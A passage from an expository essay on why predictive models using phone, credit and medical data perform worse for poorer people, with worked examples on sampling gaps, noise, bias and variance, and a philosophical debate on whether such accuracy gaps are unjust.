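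In the Santiago study, Ferres and Gauvin dropped users who averaged less than one call a day before making any correction. If poor people ration their calls, the poor users who remain are the heavy callers, and the census weights use those callers to represent everyone else. Li and colleagues warn that weighting can't fully compensate for people who generate no phone data.

Outside information can help. Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, used diaries from the American Time Use Survey, whose respondents report how they spent a day. They sorted the days into four typical patterns and matched the phone data to the diaries with the weight

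(N / M) × (group's population share / group's sample share) × (pattern's share in the diaries / pattern's share in the phone data),

where N is the population, M is the number of phone users, and the last ratio is calculated within each age and income group.

In Phoenix, Boston and New York, this reduced the average difference between the phone data and the diaries by 9.7%, and by 10.4% compared with weighting by age and income alone. These figures imply that weighting by age and income had, on average, brought the phone data no closer to the diaries. Most of the difference remained even with the new method. It can give more weight to phone owners whose days resemble those of people without phones, but the phone data contain no record of where people without phones went.

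### A bus route planned without its riders

Researchers promote mobility data for planning public transport, among other uses. Napoli and colleagues warn that planners who rely on it may overlook the people who depend on public transport most, but they describe this as a risk and do not report a case.

In a hypothetical neighbourhood of 2,000 adults, 400 have no smartphone or have one that reports too rarely to pass the filters. Many of these 400 work the early shift at a warehouse across the city. A transport agency buys phone data that covers 100 of the other 1,600 adults, 3 of whom travel to the warehouse. The agency counts each person in the data as 20 adults, so it estimates that 60 people make the trip.

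The real number is higher. Of the 1,600 residents who resemble the phone users, 3% make the trip, or 48 people. Of the 400 missing residents, 30% make it, or another 120. The agency requires 100 likely riders for a new route, so it rejects a route that 168 people could use.

The mistake is then hard to discover, because ticket sales can't measure demand for a bus that doesn't exist. Some workers share cars and others quit, so even a survey of the warehouse's staff a year later would find fewer people from the neighbourhood.

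City-wide ridership figures don't solve the problem either, because they can correct the total number of trips without showing where the missing riders want to go. In Utah, Li and colleagues had already weighted their devices by age and income, but they still had to adjust public transport trips separately, using sources that included national ridership statistics.

Complete data wouldn't guarantee the route, because an agency that knew about all 168 riders could still spend the money on a faster service for commuters. The workers would then be in the same position as the student whose movements the model described well.

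### When being absent protects people

Being in the data also carries risks. Counting trips from a neighbourhood to a warehouse requires knowing where a phone is at night and where it goes in the morning. If one of the warehouse workers is in the country illegally, the records that would help get her a bus could also lead immigration officers to her home and workplace. She may prefer to stay out of the data, even if that makes the bus less likely.

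Unlike her, a worker who is missing because he can't afford a smartphone did not choose to be absent and may have nothing to hide. He may not have much privacy either, since welfare offices and the police can hold detailed files on people who leave no phone data.

Measuring unfairness can also create new risks. Den Nijs and colleagues note that researchers could study data production more precisely by inferring each person's demographics from their movements, but argue against it because it would threaten privacy. This seems right for data that companies sell, because a file listing each phone owner's probable income or ethnicity would be useful to many people besides researchers.

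Publishing less detail reduces the danger. In their public dataset, Li and colleagues replace exact dates with the month and day of the week, exact times with half-hour intervals, and the start and end points of trips with grid cells. They still include each trip's likely route and the public transport stops used, which is enough to plan a bus route. But the company that collected the data still has the originals, and many trips ending in one grid cell before dawn can reveal where a group of workers gathers, even if the data identifies none of them.

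The agency could also find the missing riders by counting people at the warehouse gate and asking which neighbourhood they came from. It would learn about all 168 without tracking anyone or recording anyone's address.

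## Why models fit poorer people worse and what narrows the gap

A model can be less accurate for poorer people because its developers had data on too few of them, because each person's records contain too little information, because the model applies a rule that suits other people better, or because their behaviour is harder to predict. The gap can be the same size in every case, but the remedies differ. Signing up more low-income customers won't make a lender's model much more accurate for them if each has only one loan on file.

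### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's average error into three parts: noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the same inputs. Bias comes from the kind of model the developers chose, such as a straight line where the true relationship is curved. Variance comes from the particular people in the training data. A high-variance model gives different predictions when its developers train it on a different sample.

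For squared errors, the parts simply add up:

average squared error = noise + bias + variance.

Suppose a household spends 80 in half of all weeks and 120 in the other half, and nothing in its records indicates which is coming. The best prediction is 100, which is always off by 20, so the noise is 20² = 400. Now suppose the model is equally likely to predict 80 or 100, depending on the training sample. Its average prediction is 90, which is 10 below the best one, so the bias is 10² = 100. Each prediction is 10 away from that average, so the variance is also 10² = 100. The average squared error is the sum of these three parts, 600.

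If this household is typical of poorer households, and the researcher has similar figures for richer ones, the accuracy gap splits in the same way:

| | Poorer households | Richer households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Bias | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Variance | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Average squared error | 600 | 350 | 250 |

In this example, more training data would reduce the variance, and a more suitable model would reduce the bias. The remaining gap of 100 would persist until the developers found new information about the households.

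In yes-or-no predictions, variance can lower the error. If a model usually gets a certain kind of person wrong, a version trained on an unusual sample may get that person right by accident.

Variance is the easiest part to measure. A researcher retrains the model on many random samples and records how much the predictions change. Noise and bias are hard to separate because both depend on the best possible predictor. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that this predictor is typically unavailable in practice. Comparing two models that use the same inputs helps a little, because the noise is the same for both and any difference in error that variance doesn't explain must come from bias.

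### Too few examples

To find out whether a group has too few examples, researchers draw a learning curve for it. They train the model on random subsets of increasing size and measure the group's error on people outside those subsets. Chen and colleagues describe the curve by

error = a / nᵇ + c,

where n is the number of training examples from the group, and a, b and c are numbers that the researcher estimates. The last of these, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

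Suppose the error is 2/√n + 0.25 for poorer users and 2/√n + 0.20 for richer ones, where n is the number of users from that group in the training data. With 400 poorer and 10,000 richer users, the errors are 0.35 and 0.22, a gap of 0.13. Adding 1,200 poorer users cuts the gap to 0.08, and adding another 8,400 cuts it to 0.05. Even an unlimited number of poorer users would leave a gap of 0.03.

Chen and colleagues drew such curves for a model that used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, but this gap shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. When trained on most of the 32,561 records, the model missed about 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The curves implied that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

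More data did much less to narrow the gap in the opposite error, which is predicting a high income for a lower earner. The model made this error for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women, and the projected gap with unlimited data was still about 8 points. A developer who looked only at missed high earners would overestimate the benefit of collecting more data.

A group's size is also an unreliable guide to whether it needs more examples. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients.

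Developers who collect data in stages can choose whose data to collect next. Kumar and colleagues, who audited movement predictions in Texas, tested a method for this in one Texas county. After each batch of 1,000 users, they retrained the model and measured its accuracy for each group. They then gave each remaining user a chance of selection proportional to

[group's accuracy × (group's users so far + 1)]^(−β).

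With β = 0, all users are equally likely to be picked. With β = 100, the method almost always picks from the group with the lowest product of accuracy and number of users. If one group's product is 5% higher than another's, each of its users is about 130 times less likely to be picked.

The table shows the final top-20 accuracy of the better of the two models they tested.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Everyone | Sum of the gaps between all pairs |
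|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling (β = 0) | 52.6% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 25.2 points |
| Weighted sampling (β = 100) | 52.3% | 49.3% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 50.5% | 15.8 points |

For the better model, the sum of the gaps fell by 37%, mostly because accuracy rose for the two groups with the least accurate predictions. For the other model, it fell by only 8%. The reductions were larger early in data collection, up to 50% for the better model and 30% for the other, but weighted sampling also made the models slightly less accurate overall at that stage. Kumar and colleagues summarise their result as a reduction of up to 40%.

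The researchers didn't know users' race or ethnicity, so they sorted users into four clusters by how they moved, made the clusters match the census shares of the four groups, and named them after those groups. The experiment therefore shows that weighted sampling can narrow gaps between people with different movement patterns. The method might do less for income groups, because people with similar incomes can move in very different ways.

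The method is meant for choosing users before buying their data, but its labels come from clusters based on users' movements, which a developer would know only after buying the data. A developer could use home neighbourhoods instead, but would then have to test whether the method still works.

### Thin and messy records

Lenders rely on credit scores, which summarise a person's record of borrowing and repayment. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested how well a widely used American score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default among mortgage applicants. They used credit reports for 50 million people.

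Lenders never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at applicants' other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. They counted applicants as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on one of these debts within two years. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their credit report, so this method covers nearly all refused applicants.

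The measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who repaid had a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest, and 7% lower for racial and ethnic minorities than for others. These are relative differences, so a 9% drop would take an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.73. The income figures are a credit bureau's estimates of individual income, which are better than neighbourhood averages but not as good as tax returns.

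Blattner and Nelson trained their own credit-scoring models on 364,979 applicants and found that neither using a separate model for each group nor giving the smaller group more weight made a meaningful difference to the gap. They tested separate models because American rules keep race and income out of credit scores, so one formula has to work for everyone. They tested the extra weight because low-income applicants are a minority of the people whose data shape that formula. The findings held both for a simple logistic regression and for more flexible methods that used 219 items from the credit reports.

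Having fewer people to learn from does not seem to explain why separate models failed. When Blattner and Nelson reduced the majority's training data to the size of the minority's, accuracy for the majority hardly fell. The separate models also relied on similar variables in similar ways, which suggests that the same credit history means much the same thing whoever has it.

The contents of the credit files explained much more of the gap in accuracy. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people with a severe past default, compared with 0.82 for people with no past defaults. Low-income and minority applicants more often had few accounts, short histories and past defaults.

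Blattner and Nelson then divided the files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether they included a mortgage. They calculated how large the gap would be if the score were equally accurate for both groups within each type, so that only the mix of files differed. For minority applicants, the gap would be 0.025, or 46% of the full gap of 0.054. Across the groups they compared, the mix of files explained 46% to 53% of the gap. These estimates are rough because the AUC compares pairs of people, who often have different types of file.

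Most of the unexplained gap was among people who had never defaulted, for whom the score has to predict a first default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that low-income and minority borrowers may be more likely to lose income suddenly. If so, longer credit histories would not close the whole gap.

Thin files increase what Chen and colleagues call noise. A lender with only the credit file can't reduce this noise, but one who also saw applicants' rent payments, for example, might predict much better.

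Blattner and Nelson probably go too far when they conclude that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix the problem. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with their own machine learning model, which was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled low-quality data better. Since nobody knows how accurate the best possible model would be, some of the error that Blattner and Nelson attribute to the credit files may come from the models they tried. Their evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that separate models and reweighting do little for these applicants.

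In a simulation of the mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would reduce the differences in approval rates by up to half. The simulation assumes that lenders already have the better information, so it doesn't show how much any particular remedy would reduce those differences.

The information is hard to get because people build a credit history by borrowing. Someone whom lenders refuse today will still have a thin file next year. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some applicants with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Borrowers who repay would get better files. But some would default, which would cost the lender money and leave those borrowers with the kind of record that makes scores least accurate.

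### A rule that suits other people

A single rule for everyone will mostly fit the people who make up most of the training data. Suppose 900 richer residents each make 10 trips a week, 100 poorer residents each make 4, and a simple model predicts the same number for everyone. Squared error is lowest if the model predicts the average, 9.4, which is off by 0.6 for richer residents and by 5.4 for poorer ones. Doubling the number of residents in both groups leaves these errors unchanged, because they come from bias, not variance.

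Giving the two groups equal weight moves the prediction to 7, which is off by 3 for everyone. The gap disappears, but the average error rises from 1.08 to 3. A better remedy is to add a variable that separates the groups. If all the richer residents own cars and none of the poorer ones do, a model that uses car ownership can predict both groups perfectly.

One test for this problem is to train a model on one group and see how well it works for another. Fan and colleagues did this with the travel surveys from five cities that they used to study how people of different status mix. Their model estimated how many shops, schools, restaurants and other places a person was exposed to in a day. They trained it on one of four income groups, tested it on the other three, and compared the results with those of a model trained on all four.

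Training the model on a single income group reduced its accuracy for the other groups by 12% to 19% when its input was the places within a 15-minute walk of a person's home. The loss was only 2% to 7% when the input covered places in the whole area the person travelled through that day. Accuracy means R², averaged over the kinds of place.

The smaller loss offers planners limited reassurance, because the model uses the area a person travelled through. That area already reveals a lot about where they went, so the prediction depends less on assumptions about their habits. A planner forecasting tomorrow's trips doesn't have this information and has to rely on something more like the home-based model.

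Some of the loss in accuracy may also have come from training on fewer examples, since one income group is only about a quarter of the sample. But the loss grew as the income difference between the training and test groups widened, which is hard to explain by sample size alone. Richer and poorer residents seem to use similar surroundings differently. In practice, developers rarely leave an income group out of the training data completely, so the resulting gaps will usually be smaller than in the experiment.

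A model can fit some people badly even when everyone supplies the same amount of data. Analytis and Hager tested recommendation algorithms on two datasets, one in which 2,513 people had all rated the same portraits and another in which 14,116 people had all rated the same 100 jokes. The algorithms were still much more accurate for some people than for others. Two measures of a person's tastes, how closely their ratings matched other people's on average and how much that match varied across those other people, accounted for 72% to 86% of the variation in accuracy for the portraits. For the jokes, they accounted for 64% to 71% with most of the algorithms.

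Recommendation algorithms that predict a person's ratings from those of other people may be less accurate for someone with unusual tastes, because few other users resemble them. It is unknown whether poorer people more often have unusual tastes, and the answer could easily depend on the service. A film site may serve its poor users badly if most of its users are well-off, and its well-off users badly if most are poor.

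Training a separate model for each group reduces this kind of bias but can increase variance, because each model learns from fewer people. When Chen and colleagues tried this in early tests, error rates rose for all groups. A single model that can use relevant differences between people, such as car ownership, usually avoids this problem.

### Behaviour that is harder to predict

Some people's behaviour is harder to predict, whatever the model. Suppose people in one group go to their usual shop on 90% of days and people in another group do so on 60%. If nothing in the data indicates when they will go elsewhere, the best prediction is always the usual shop. That prediction is right 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. A more sophisticated model can't improve on these figures, because whenever it predicts a different shop, it will probably be wrong.

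Chen and colleagues prove more generally that when noise differs between groups, no model can have the same error for both unless it uses additional information or adds bias or variance. In the example, a developer without new information could equalise accuracy only by making predictions worse for the people who go to their usual shop 90% of the time.

New information can make a model much more accurate. If people in the less predictable group choose where to shop according to their shift rota, a model that includes the rota could predict their choice correctly every time.

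Poorer people's behaviour could be harder to predict than richer people's, because of irregular working hours and unstable incomes, or easier, because of fixed factory shifts and tight budgets. Finding out which requires data on the behaviour in question.

How a task is defined can make some people harder to predict. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict where residents of Shenzhen, China, go next. In 55.3% of their 1,000 cases, the person went somewhere they had already been that week. A method that picks only from those places can therefore be right at most 55.3% of the time. The limit would be lower for a group that goes to new places more often.

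Low accuracy alone does not prove that people are unpredictable. In the Shenzhen test, the language model GPT-5.5 ranked the correct place first in 18.5% of cases, while a simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person had visited them did so in 33.0%. Someone who saw only the language model's results would have greatly overestimated the irreducible error.

Researchers can estimate the irreducible error by finding people with nearly identical inputs and checking how often their outcomes differ. Chen and colleagues used this method on the census data and estimated that the best possible model would be wrong about 10% to 19% of men and 4% to 7% of women. With another method, the range for men was 0.1% to 4%. Both methods suggested that men's incomes were harder to predict than women's, but the two ranges for men don't overlap, so such estimates are a weak basis for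 telling poorer people that nothing can be done.

A more practical approach is to find the groups with the largest gap and collect more information about them. Among managers and executives, Chen and colleagues' model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. The researchers suggest dividing the broad category of managers into more specific jobs.

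### When the best model has unequal accuracy

Pfohl and colleagues show that unequal accuracy doesn't even require poorer people to behave differently from richer people in the same situation. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 50% of patients with ambiguous ones, whatever their income, and that nobody could do better. If 20% of richer patients and 40% of poorer patients have ambiguous symptoms, the accuracy is

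richer: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

poorer: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

The 9-point gap comes entirely from the mix of cases, so the reweighting that Pfohl and colleagues use would remove it, as it did in the shift-work example.

The right comparison depends on how the groups differ, and Pfohl and colleagues work out which one to use:

| How the groups differ | Give both groups the same mix of |
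|---|---|
| Their inputs differ, but the same inputs lead to the same outcomes | Inputs |
| The outcome is more common in one group, but affects the inputs in the same way | Outcomes, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| In any other way | Risk scores, if the model is the best possible one for each group |

The second row might apply to a disease that causes the same symptoms in everyone but is more common among the poor. Suppose a model detects 90% of sick people and correctly clears 70% of healthy ones in both income groups. If half of poorer patients and a tenth of richer ones are sick, the model's accuracy is 80% for poorer patients and 72% for richer ones. The gap disappears when sick patients are compared only with sick patients, and healthy with healthy.

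These comparisons can explain a gap without justifying it. A useless model that labelled every patient healthy would pass the test in the first row, because patients with the same symptoms would get the same prediction and have the same chance of being sick. Even with the best possible model, a doctor might still ask why so many poorer patients have ambiguous symptoms. If their medical test results are incomplete, the remedy is to do more medical tests.

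### Faulty labels

All these tests assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the records are wrong more often for poorer people, the worse model can appear more accurate.

Suppose 20 of 100 poorer residents have dementia, but doctors have diagnosed only 10 of them. One model predicts the diagnoses perfectly, and another identifies everyone who actually has dementia:

| | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy | Cases found |
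|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts diagnoses | 100% | 90% | 10 of 20 |
| Model that predicts dementia | 90% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

A developer who assumes the records are correct will choose the model that misses half the cases. If doctors diagnose every case among richer residents, this model will also seem to have no accuracy gap, even though the true gap is 10 points. More training data would only make it better at predicting who gets a diagnosis.

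Pfohl and colleagues point out that researchers can't detect this kind of error from the data alone. They need to know how the errors got into the records, or have a better measurement for at least some people. In the dementia example, a clinic could examine a random sample of residents, including those without a diagnosis, and compare the results with their records.

Credit reports may have a similar fault, because some lenders never report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson looked into this using records from a separate bureau for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans usually repaid from the borrower's next wages. Adding these records to their models did not narrow the accuracy gap. But the records were added as inputs for predicting defaults on ordinary loans, so this is a better test of whether payday loan records help predict those defaults than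 of whether the recorded defaults are complete.

Recorded outcomes can also mislead when some people are missing from the data. If a hospital's records include only people who sought treatment, and sicker people were more likely to seek it, a model trained on those records will overestimate how common the illness is among everyone else. Pfohl and colleagues show that the problem is worst when whether someone is included depends on both the outcome and something else, such as income. Then, even if a model is perfect for the hospital's patients, the same score could correspond to different risks for richer and poorer people in the wider population.

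### Adding personal attributes

One possible remedy is to include poverty as an input to the model. In theory, this helps only if richer and poorer people with the same records tend to have different outcomes. On American census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of public health insurance coverage for nearly every group, but made less difference to predictions of income.

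Wang and colleagues tested whether personal attributes improve predictions of where people go. GPT-5.5 ranked 100 possible destinations for each of 1,000 Shenzhen residents, once using only the person's recent movements and once also using their age, gender, occupation and income. Its first choice was correct 18.5% of the time without the attributes and 19.0% with them, and the 95% confidence interval for the change was −1.0 to +2.0 percentage points. Two other language models and a conventional model trained for the task showed no detectable gain either.

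Adding the attributes changed the language model's first choice in 28% of cases, and giving it another person's attributes made it 5.4 points less accurate than giving it the correct ones, so the model did not ignore the attributes. It seems to have used them to make different guesses that were no better on average.

A person's own history helped much more, raising accuracy from 5.6% with no records from previous days to 18.5% with six days of them. If poorer people's phones record fewer of their movements, as some studies of data production have found, better records would probably help them more than mentioning their income in the prompt.

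The result has two limits. It is an average, so a loss for richer residents could hide a gain for poorer ones. The task was also unusual, because the researchers made each list of 100 destinations from the 99 places nearest to the person plus the true destination, which was therefore often the farthest on the list. In a smaller test, removing the distances raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 7.7 points. Attributes might be more useful with a more realistic list.

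Adding personal attributes to a model can also make it less accurate for some of the people who provide them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms*, compared medical models with and without attributes such as age, sex and HIV status. With a standard method, adding attributes significantly increased the error rate for at least one group in four of six datasets. In a model that screens for sleep apnoea, adding them reduced the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

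This can happen because simple models add up the effects of separate attributes. Suppose low income goes with fewer trips in the suburbs, where people need cars, but not in the city centre, where they can walk. A model that subtracts the same number of trips for every low-income person will become more accurate in the suburbs and less accurate in the centre. If most low-income people in the training data live in the suburbs, average accuracy for low-income people will improve, hiding the loss of accuracy in the centre.

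Developers can avoid this by including the combination of income and location in the model, or by training a separate model for each combination. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that such changes often helped, but none helped in every case. In one set of heart patients, including combinations of age and sex made the model better for older men and worse for older women. In another dataset, separate models increased the error by about 10 percentage points for HIV-positive patients over 30.

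Their simplest remedy is to keep both the model that uses group attributes and the one that doesn't, and give each group the predictions that work better for it. They tried this when predicting deaths among patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race had raised the error by 5.2 points for Black men and by 5.0 points for men in the "other" racial category. Giving these men predictions from the model without attributes removed that increase. Developers who do this should choose the model for each group on one set of patients and measure the gain on another, because picking the better of two results in a small group will make the gain look larger than it is.

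None of these medical tests included income, but developers can check it in the same way. If predictions for poorer people are no better with income than without it, developers have no reason to ask for it. In the kidney example, Suriyakumar and colleagues calculated that using the simpler model for all men would reduce the model's error for them by about 1%, and the hospital would no longer need to ask their race.

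## Whether lower accuracy for poorer people is unfair

A model's lower accuracy for poorer people does not settle whether it is unfair to them. On one view, only decisions can be unfair, so an inaccurate prediction matters morally only if it affects a decision, such as whether to refuse a loan or cancel a bus route. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue instead that a model's unequal performance can be unjust apart from the decisions people base on it. They use the term "predictive justice" for the standard that such a model violates.

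### The argument for predictive justice

Lazar and Stone think engineers have a moral duty of their own concerning how well their models work for people whom society already disadvantages. They reject two common attitudes to fair algorithms. One is that we should forget about criteria for models and concentrate on building a just society. The other is that engineers should make models perform well and leave the social harms to policymakers.

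According to their principle, a model is just only if what it achieves for these people "cannot be improved without a disproportionate decline in its performance" for advantaged groups. Applied to poorer people, the argument has four premises:

1. The model performs worse for poorer people than for others.
2. Poorer people suffer from systematic disadvantage.
3. Developers could improve the model for poorer people without a disproportionate loss of accuracy for others.
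4. Models answer to standards of justice apart from the decisions they inform.

If all four are true, the model is unjust, even if no decision has yet harmed anyone.

Lazar and Stone would put disadvantaged groups first, both to make up for past injustice and to avoid adding to it. The second reason rests on their belief that everything from sensors to the census works better for the better-off, whose lives designers regard as normal. They consider a gap more serious when its cause is objectionable, as with exam invigilation software that works worse for darker skin partly because of how cameras handle lighter skin. They also hold powerful organisations to a higher standard, so they consider a gap in a government's model worse than the same gap in a private individual's.

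Taken literally, Lazar and Stone's principle doesn't depend on the first premise. A model that was already more accurate for poorer people would be unjust if developers could easily make it even more accurate for them. Lazar and Stone probably don't intend this, since they describe the degree of injustice in terms of avoidable underperformance.

### What counts as performing worse

A model can make one kind of error at a higher rate for one group without being worse at predicting for that group. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the example of a caving trip that is unsafe for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, so they exclude everyone whose stride is longer than a certain length. Men and women with the same stride length are equally likely to be too tall. The rule wrongly excludes 20% of the women who could safely go (20 of 100) and 50%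 of the men who could (40 of 80).

Men have the higher false positive rate because more of them are tall. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride, who are therefore just as likely to be too tall. Long concludes that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness.

This is a good objection to some complaints about models and poverty. The invented lender in the first section turned away 14% of the poorer applicants who would have repaid, compared with 3% of the richer ones, although both groups had equally good files and the model classified 90% of each group correctly. The difference arose only because a smaller share of the poorer applicants would repay.

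But the objection doesn't apply to the same lender's thin files. When the poorer applicants' files contained less information, accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. The applicants and their repayment rate were the same, so a difference in how many people repay can't explain the drop, and the model does perform worse.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes a position in between, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She thinks that when the balance between false positives and false negatives differs between two groups, the difference is a sign of possible unfairness but is not itself unfair. The same seems true of accuracy gaps.

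### A fair predictor of coin tosses

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that a perfectly fair predictor can violate most of the statistical criteria that computer scientists have proposed. His example involves people in two rooms who each have a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads. The following version has simplified numbers:

| | Coins | Correct predictions | Tails wrongly predicted as heads |
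|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 at 0.9, 10 at 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Room B | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 | 60% | 40% |

The predictor reads the chance of heads marked on each person's coin and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It uses the best possible information about everyone and ignores which room they are in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to the people in room B. Yet it fails the tests of equal accuracy and equal false positive rates. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, he regards only calibration within groups as necessary for fairness, and the predictor satisfies it.

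Lazar and Stone reply that Hedden's example leaves out everything that makes unequal performance unjust, because neither room has a history of injustice, nothing is at stake, and the gap is merely a statistical artefact. They are right, and even without this reply their principle would not count the predictor as unjust, since nobody could improve the predictions for room B. Hedden's example shows that unequal accuracy isn't always unfair, but Lazar and Stone don't claim that it is.

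They add that the game would start to seem unfair if people played it repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached. That is plausible, but it supports their opponents' view. If the predictor becomes unfair only once people in room B start losing something, the unfairness seems to come from the losses.

According to a research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and some of the criteria he rejects may be necessary for them. In an objection described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu points out that a score calibrated for one pair of groups won't be calibrated for every other group those people belong to, unless it is perfectly accurate. For example, a credit score could be right on average for poor people as a whole but too low for poor people in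 the countryside.

Lazar and Stone's answer to Hedden depends heavily on who counts as disadvantaged, which they leave open. A low-income graduate student is in a different position from someone whose family has been poor for generations, but a dataset may put both in the same income bracket. Lazar and Stone's principle also doesn't support a complaint from a well-paid lawyer who goes only to the office and home, even if a movement model is as inaccurate for the lawyer as for a factory worker. Someone who thinks everybody is entitled to a reasonably accurate prediction would say the lawyer and the factory worker both have a complaint.

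### Unavoidable gaps and disproportionate losses

Under the principle of predictive justice, a gap in accuracy is unjust only if developers could reduce it. This answers the objection that the principle demands the impossible, since even the best possible model can be less accurate for one group than for another. But it is difficult to decide what developers could have done.

A lender that can use only existing credit files may be unable to make more accurate predictions for applicants with thin files. If it can also ask for records of rent payments, it may be able to avoid the accuracy gap. But collecting those records costs money and exposes people who may have good reasons not to have their data collected. The principle weighs gains in accuracy for one group only against losses in accuracy for another, so a workable version would also have to account for this expense and exposure.

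The word "disproportionate" also needs interpretation. Suppose a city's model has an error rate of 30% for 100 poorer residents and 10% for 900 richer ones. Developers consider three changes:

| | Error for poorer residents | Error for richer residents | Fewer mistakes about poorer residents | More mistakes about richer residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 30% → 20% | 10% → 11% | 10 | 9 |
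| Change B | 30% → 20% | 10% → 12% | 10 | 18 |
| Change C | 30% → 29% | 10% → 25% | 1 | 135 |

Change A is clearly acceptable and change C clearly isn't. Whether change B is acceptable depends on whether the developers count percentage points or mistakes. Poorer residents gain five times as many percentage points of accuracy as richer residents lose, but the change adds nearly twice as many mistakes for richer residents as it removes for poorer ones.

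One way to decide is to choose a weight w for each mistake about a poorer resident, with a mistake about a richer one counting as 1. Change B is then worthwhile if

w × 10 > 18,

so w has to be more than 1.8. Change C would require a weight above 135. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses a weight of this kind and distinguishes it from the amount of data on each group. Developers can collect extra data on poorer people without caring more about mistakes that affect them.

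No calculation can determine how much weight to give equality between groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate this with an imaginary city that pays for rides to court so that fewer people miss their hearings. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that gets the most people to court produces 730 extra appearances and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduces the number of extra appearances to 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that neither policy is the single correct one, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a more equal split is worth 20 missed hearings.

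Some real cases are easier to judge. When Kumar and colleagues collected more data from the movement groups with the least accurate predictions, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for the worst-served group and fell by 0.3 points for the best-served one. If the groups with the least accurate predictions are disadvantaged, a developer who could have collected data this way but chose random sampling would violate the principle on almost any reading of "disproportionate".

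### Whether only effects matter

The most controversial premise is that a model can be unjust regardless of the decisions made with it. If a researcher had a model that predicted people's movements with twice the error for poorer people, but never used it, the model might be bad, but it would be hard to identify anyone who had been wronged.

The harm from an error also depends on how people use the prediction. Long imagines a government that uses scores for the risk of rearrest to decide who gets a cash payment, rather than who stays in jail. Defendants with high scores get the money, so a false positive benefits them. Equalising false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the payment. Long writes that the decisions are what primarily matter, but leaves open in a footnote that predictions themselves can be a kind of wrong.

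Lazar and Stone accept that just decisions matter more than just predictions, but they give several reasons for judging the two separately. People often justify a decision by citing the prediction behind it, so the justification becomes circular if they also judge the prediction by the decision it leads to. Lazar and Stone also worry that engineers who judge models only by their consequences will adjust them to serve political ends, bypassing the people with the authority to make those choices.

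These are good reasons for a division of labour between engineers and decision-makers, but they don't show that an unused model can wrong anybody. Lazar and Stone's concern that models help sustain injustice is also about effects, though diffuse ones. Their arguments support the weaker claim that developers should meet a standard of equal service that doesn't depend on predicting every use of the model.

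In keeping with this weaker claim, they suggest that developers test a model over a range of reasonable decision thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented lender's model is less accurate for poorer applicants with thin files. At 0.7, it is still correct for 90% of richer applicants, but every poorer applicant scores below the threshold, so it is correct only for the 58% who would not have repaid. The developer can conclude that the model works worse for poorer applicants without knowing which threshold the lender will choose.

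### Two ways to decide where police go

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a different test of fairness in *Evidence Without Injustice*. In a brief discussion of Lazar and Stone's principle, they agree that unequal performance matters more when injustice causes it, but argue that the principle misses an important kind of unfairness.

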